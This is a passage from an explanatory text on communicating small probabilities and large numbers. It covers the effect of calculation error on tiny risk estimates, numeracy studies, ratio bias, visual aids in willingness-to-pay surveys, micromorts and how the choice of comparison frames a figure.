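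P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation rests on a mistake, and the risk would then be 1 in 100. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. The risk is 11 times the calculated one, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The table changes one assumption at a time.

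| Calculated risk | Chance of a mistake | Risk if there is a mistake | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The calculated risk in the last row is a thousand times smaller than in the first, but the total hardly falls. Once the chance of a mistake makes up most of the total, more elaborate calculations of the same kind are a waste of effort. It is better to have other people check the work, or to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first.

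Mistakes of this kind have happened. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

The argument is most open to dispute in the third row, because the result depends on the risk if the calculation is mistaken, and nobody can calculate that. Ord and his co-authors applied their reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A mistake in the safety argument would remove one reason for thinking the collider safe, but it wouldn't make the collider dangerous, and a physicist might still put the chance of disaster at far less than 1 in 100.

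The possibility of error matters much more for small estimates than for large ones, because the true chance can be thousands of times higher than a tiny estimate but can't be lower by more than the estimate itself. A 5% risk stays very close to 5% after allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

One reason not to take the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million at face value is that the people who gave it had not calculated it, so the chance that it is badly wrong must be far more than 1 in 1,000. Someone who was 99% sure of it, and gave a 1% chance that the 5% estimate was right, would have to put the total risk at about 1 in 2,000. But this argument works only if it is reasonable to give the 5% estimate a 1% chance. That estimate came from the same people, who may have picked it because the box asked for a percentage.

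## Rewriting large numbers and small chances so that readers can use them

The people who estimated the chance of human extinction had to come up with a tiny number themselves. More often, people read one in a news report or medical leaflet, and writing it differently might help them respond to its size. How much it helps depends partly on how well they already handle percentages and odds.

### How many adults can convert a small chance

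Psychologists usually measure numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with a short quiz. For *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography* (1997), Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues drew a random sample of 500 female veterans in New England and analysed the answers of 287. The women had to say how many heads to expect in 1,000 flips of a fair coin, how many of 1,000 ticket holders would win a prize if the chance was 1%, and what percentage of tickets would win a car if the chance was 1 in 1,000. Only 16% got all three right, and 30% got none right. The car question was the hardest, with about one woman in five correctly answering 0.1%.

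The women also read how much mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer, then estimated their own risk of dying from it with and without screening. Schwartz and colleagues counted the two estimates as accurate if they differed by as much as the information implied. Of the women who got no quiz questions right, 6% were accurate, compared with 40% of those who got all three right. Numeracy made a large difference to accuracy with all four versions of the information.

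Education helps less than one might expect. Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001), in *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples*, tested 463 well-educated adults aged 40 and over. Between 16% and 20% got the easiest questions wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk.

In national samples of about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans surveyed in July 2008, only 24% of the Americans and 46% of the Germans could turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. In both countries, almost 30% couldn't pick the largest risk out of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. In that format the largest risk has the smallest number after "1 in", which is easy to get backwards. Doctors do better, but a quarter of the 85 tested at a New Hampshire hospital got the 1-in-1,000 question wrong.

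A newer poll covered many more countries with an easier question. In 2019 it asked 153,165 people in 141 countries whether 10% is bigger than, smaller than or the same as 1 out of 10. *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world* (Bruine de Bruin and Slovic, 2021) reports that 32% of people in high-income countries and 76% in low-income ones didn't answer "the same". These figures include people who said they didn't know, so they overstate how many held a wrong belief. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults in its member countries, and 37% in the United States, scored at the lowest levels in a 2023 test of reading and arithmetic. These figures count anyone who scored that low in either subject, so the share for arithmetic alone is lower.

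Many people who pass these quizzes still struggle when a problem combines several percentages. For *Measuring Risk Literacy* (2012), Cokely, Galesic and colleagues gave the 2001 quiz and a harder one to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students. The participants averaged 9.7 out of 11 on the old quiz but only 1.6 out of 4 on the new one. One question on the new quiz describes a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with a probability of 20%, and any other mushroom with a probability of 5%. The question is how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red.

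The problem is easier to solve with counts than with percentages. Out of 100 mushrooms, 20 are red, and 4 of those are poisonous. Of the other 80, 4 are poisonous. So 4 of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red, or 50%. This version contains the same information, but the reader no longer has to work out what each percentage is a percentage of.

### Three effects of wording

Rewriting a chance can also distort how people judge it. In 1994 the psychologists Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered students $1 for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl had 1 red bean among 10, and the large one had 5 to 9 among 100, depending on the trial. About 60% of the students chose the large bowl when it held 9 red beans, and nearly a quarter did so even when it held 5, which halved their chance of winning. Many said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance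 with more red beans. Psychologists call this ratio bias.

In 2006 Ellen Peters and others gave people who had taken a numeracy quiz a similar choice, between a bowl with a 9 in 100 chance and one with a 1 in 10 chance. A third of the lower scorers chose the 9 in 100 bowl, which had the worse odds, compared with 5% of the higher scorers.

The mistake costs very little, since a 9% chance of $1 is worth only a cent less than a 10% chance. Mathieu Lefebvre, Ferdinand Vieider and Marie Claire Villeval reported in 2011 that the bias disappeared when they paid people enough to care and removed the effects of question order, and they doubted that the bias mattered for policy. However, someone reading a leaflet about a rare side effect is not paid for careful arithmetic, so the low-stakes experiments may be closer to that situation.

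In a 1997 paper, Kimihiko Yamagishi described how people rated the riskiness of 11 causes of death after reading how many people each one killed, either out of 100 or out of 10,000. They rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the first death rate (12.86%) is only about half the second. People apparently reacted to the number of deaths and paid too little attention to the size of the group.

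In 2011 Stefania Pighin and others reported that people found a medical risk larger and more worrying when it was written in the form "1 in X", such as "1 in 12", than when it was written as an equal ratio of larger numbers, such as "10 in 120". They called this the "1 in X" effect and recommended that doctors avoid the form. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues repeated the comparison five times in a 2014 paper, and three of the five attempts found no significant difference. When they pooled their results with the original ones, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, the effect remained but was smaller than first reported, at 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54). With an effect of that size, the average person who reads "1 in 12" rates the risk higher than about two-thirds of those who read "10 in 120".

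We would expect the opposite from ratio bias, because 10 is more than 1. Nobody has fully explained why the count matters more with jelly beans than with medical risks. Perhaps people picture a particular patient when they read "1 in 12", but have no one to picture when they see a bowl of beans. Writers can't rely on a rule such as "larger numbers seem riskier".

Writers can make risks much easier to compare by giving them all the same denominator. If every risk is out of 10,000, readers only need to compare the numerators. In an American survey about car safety, 32% of people didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. The difference is plain when the second risk is written as 10 in 100,000. According to a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), using the same denominator throughout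 a survey largely removes this difficulty.

Using one denominator works less well when the risks are very far apart. With a denominator of 10 million, a chance of 1 in 10 million is written as 1 and a chance of 1 in 100 as 100,000. The small chances are easy to read, but the reader has to judge large numbers.

### Dots, scales and payments

People may like a chart without responding any better to the numbers in it. *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) used a survey about car airbags to test whether visual aids made the amount people would pay follow the size of the risk reduction. In an earlier survey by Hammitt and Graham, people would pay only 23% more when the risk reduction doubled from 5 to 10 in 10,000.

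The researchers recruited Americans by telephone, mailed most of them a visual aid and called back. The survey offered a side-impact airbag that would cut the yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. The starting risk was 2.5 in 10,000 in half of the versions and 2.0 in the other half, so the airbag removed twice as much risk in the first half. Under the economic theory described earlier, people should pay about twice as much for the larger reduction.

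One group got a sheet with 25,000 dots and a page that explained how many that is (25,000 days is about 68 years). A second group got a ladder of risks on a logarithmic scale, and a third got one on a linear scale. Both ladders showed familiar risks, such as death by lightning, and described chances in terms of places (a 1 in 10,000 risk means about one death in a small town). A fourth group got no visual aid.

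The workshop papers that the Environmental Law Institute published contain preliminary results from 1,104 interviews. The slopes below are calculated from them.

| Visual aid | People | Payment for the larger cut, divided by payment for the smaller | Log-log slope | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | 1.10 | 0.14 | −0.42 to 0.70 |
| Linear scale | 288 | 1.37 | 0.46 | −0.11 to 1.03 |
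| Logarithmic scale | 264 | 1.65 | 0.72 | 0.16 to 1.28 |
| 25,000 dots | 275 | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 to 1.53 |

People who saw the dots would pay almost twice as much for twice the reduction in risk, while people with no visual aid would pay nearly the same for either airbag. In the published paper, all three groups with a visual aid would pay significantly more for the larger reduction, but the group without one would not. The amounts were consistent with payment in proportion to the risk reduction for the groups shown the dots or the logarithmic scale, but not for the group shown the linear scale.

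These are among the best results for any remedy, but the margins of error are wide. In the preliminary data, the difference between the dots and no visual aid is only borderline statistically significant, and the difference between the dots and the linear scale could easily be due to chance. The ladders also came with the comparisons to towns and cities, so the experiment can't show how much the scale itself contributed.

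A sheet of dots is also impractical for very small risks. On a sheet of 25,000 dots, the larger cut in risk, 1 in 10,000, is two and a half dots. Showing a risk of 1 in a million as a single dot would take 40 such sheets, and a risk of 1 in 10 million would take 400. The logarithmic ladder can show such risks, but it shows a tenfold difference as one step, so readers have to know what a step means.

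A verbal analogy for the risk did less well. In their earlier survey, Hammitt and Graham told some people that a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 is like 105 minutes in a year. Those people's payments were no more sensitive to the size of the risk than other people's. One possible reason is that 105 minutes sounds neither long nor short until the reader compares it with the 525,600 minutes in a year, which is another large number.

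### A rainforest in a headset

Videos and virtual reality can show things that dots can't, such as how much forest a conservation programme would protect. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, tested both with 246 people, mostly students. Each person spent nine minutes viewing scenes of the Amazon rainforest, either in a video on a tablet or through a virtual-reality headset in a humid room at 32°C that smelled of wet soil. Both versions ended with a satellite view that zoomed to show 20% and 50% of the Amazon, and people then decided how much they would pay to protect each share.

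| Format | Mean offer for 20% | Mean offer for 50% | Elasticity reported | Median offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | £6.27 | £10.49 | 0.58 | £3 and £5 |
| Virtual reality | £7.20 | £12.76 | 0.59 | £3 and £5 |

People who used the virtual reality headset rated their sense of being in the rainforest at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the video, and they were also somewhat more moved. But their payments followed the size of the programme no better, so a researcher who judged the two formats by people's impressions would have wrongly recommended the more expensive headset.

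Half of the participants made real donations to the conservation charity WWF. They gave far less than the others said they would. For 20% of the forest, the video group donated £2.27 on average, while those with a hypothetical choice offered £10.34. Yet the response to size was about the same in both groups. So a survey can badly overstate how much people will pay and still measure fairly well how their payments rise with the size of the programme.

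Chung's results don't show that video helps, because nobody in the experiment read a plain text description. Each participant also valued both programmes, and people who see two sizes side by side nearly always offer more for the larger one. Chung randomised which programme came first, so comparing only the first answers would be a stricter test, but the main analysis uses both answers from everyone. The percentages, 20% and 50%, are also easy to compare, so an elasticity of 0.58 for them is weak evidence of whether a video could help anyone distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000.

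### Comparisons in the news

Journalists can add a short comparison to help readers understand a number. Pablo Barrio, Daniel Goldstein and Jake Hofman tested this in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (2016). They recruited people online to write comparisons for numbers in news articles, such as that 300 million firearms in the United States is about one for every person. They then ran three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people in total, in which some participants read the numbers with a comparison and others without.

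The comparisons helped people remember numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not seen and spot figures the researchers had altered. These are good tests because they measure how well readers can use a number rather than whether they liked the sentence. In a 2018 follow-up, Christopher Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein found that the benefits lasted six weeks.

Someone who remembers "one gun per person" can work out 300 million from the population, which explains the improved recall. The experiments don't show whether that reader would also respond to the number's size, for example by reacting differently to 30 million guns than to 300 million.

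Christina Boyce-Jacino, Peters and others ran four experiments for a 2022 paper, *Large Numbers Cause Magnitude Neglect*. They compared how Americans judged government spending, such as coronavirus relief, when shown the total and when shown the cost per person. People distinguished expensive programmes from cheap ones better when they read the cost per person.

The improvement helps explain why people have trouble with large sums. With 330 million people, $100 billion is about $300 each and $2 trillion is about $6,000 each. Most people know what they could do with $300 or $6,000, so each figure means something even when they see it alone. The second sum is 20 times the first in both versions, so dividing by the population should make no difference if people simply sensed the ratio between two amounts, as they do with dots. Comparison scenarios also seemed to help people judge the safety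 of chemical plants by making a single figure meaningful.

Dividing costs by the population makes every national programme look small. Readers may then tell a $300 programme from a $6,000 one and still approve of both too readily, because $300 a person sounds modest even when the total is $100 billion. A study that records only whether people rank programmes correctly would miss this.

### Micromorts

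In the 1970s, Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, proposed a common unit for the risk of death, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 10 micromorts, and a risk of 1 in 10 million is 0.1. Unlike the X in "1 in X", the number of micromorts rises with the risk, and people can add micromorts together as long as the risks are small.

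Driving is a convenient example. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 1.2 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. Dividing one in a million by that rate gives

0.000001 / 0.000000012 ≈ 83 miles

so each 83 miles of driving adds about one micromort, counting pedestrians and passengers as well as drivers. Spread over 340 million residents, the same deaths come to about 116 micromorts per person per year, or one every three days.

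The United States Parachute Association counted 9 skydiving deaths in about 3.88 million jumps in 2024. That is 2.3 micromorts a jump, about the same risk as driving 190 miles. Because chance strongly affects a count as small as nine, the underlying risk that year could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.1 to 4.4 micromorts a jump.

A common unit such as the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, lets people compare activities they would not otherwise compare and set a consistent price on safety. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at $5.8 million, which is $5.80 per micromort. By that figure, a rule that costs $50 for each micromort it removes is a poor use of money, and readers can see this without comparing numbers in the millions.

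Micromorts also make it easy to compare the two chemical plants in the earlier example with driving. A year of living near the plant with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds as much risk as driving 830 miles, and a year near the one with a risk of 1 in 10 million adds as much as driving 8 miles. Most people have a good idea of the difference between those two trips. "10 micromorts" and "0.1 micromorts" would probably help much less, because few people know whether 10 micromorts is a lot. Hardly anyone has tested whether laypeople respond more in proportion to risks given in micromorts, so the main argument for the unit is that it simplifies the arithmetic.

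Micromorts also leave out much of what people care about. They count a death at 20 the same as a death at 90, and a sudden death the same as one after a long illness. Averages hide large differences between people. The risk per mile is much lower than average for a sober driver in daylight and much higher for a drunk driver at night. A figure such as 0.1 looks equally reliable whether it comes from counting millions of jumps or from an engineer's model of an accident that has never happened.

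Finally, the daily risk of dying varies greatly with age. The average American's risk from all causes is about 25 micromorts a day, but it is about 3 for people in their early twenties and nearly 400 for those over 85. One skydive therefore roughly doubles a young person's risk for the day, but would barely change a 90-year-old's, assuming the jump were no more dangerous at that age.

### Choosing what to compare with

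A writer can make the same number look large or small by choosing what to compare it with. The table expresses $1 billion of yearly US government spending in three ways, using a population of 342 million, federal spending of about $7 trillion in 2025 and a median household income of $83,730 in 2024.

| Reference | $1 billion is |
|---|---|
| Each resident | $2.92 per person |
| All federal spending | 0.014% of the total |
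| Household income | the yearly income of about 12,000 typical households |

All three comparisons are correct, but the first two make the sum seem trivial and the third makes it seem like a great deal of money. Which one is fair depends on the question. The share of federal spending is relevant to whether cutting a $1 billion programme would balance the budget. None of the three is much use for deciding whether the programme is worth having, and a comparison with another programme that has the same purpose would be better.

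Percentages that don't say what they are a percentage of cause the most confusion in medicine. Randomised trials suggest that mammography screening lowers deaths from breast cancer from about 5 to 4 in every 1,000 women. A leaflet can describe that as one fewer death per 1,000 women or as a 20% reduction, which sounds far more impressive. In one European survey, 27% of British women believed that screening would save 200 of every 1,000 women from dying of breast cancer. That is 20% of all the women screened, not 20% of the 5 who would have died, and it overstates the benefit 200-fold.

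References can also raise or lower people's answers without making them more accurate, as the ten examples in the odds version of the extinction question may have done. Researchers can check for this by giving different groups different references for the same number. If readers who compare a plant's risk with driving and readers who compare it with lightning reach very different opinions of the plant, the choice of reference strongly affects their opinions. Researchers can also vary the risk and see whether people who read about the more dangerous plant are more worried, whichever reference they got.
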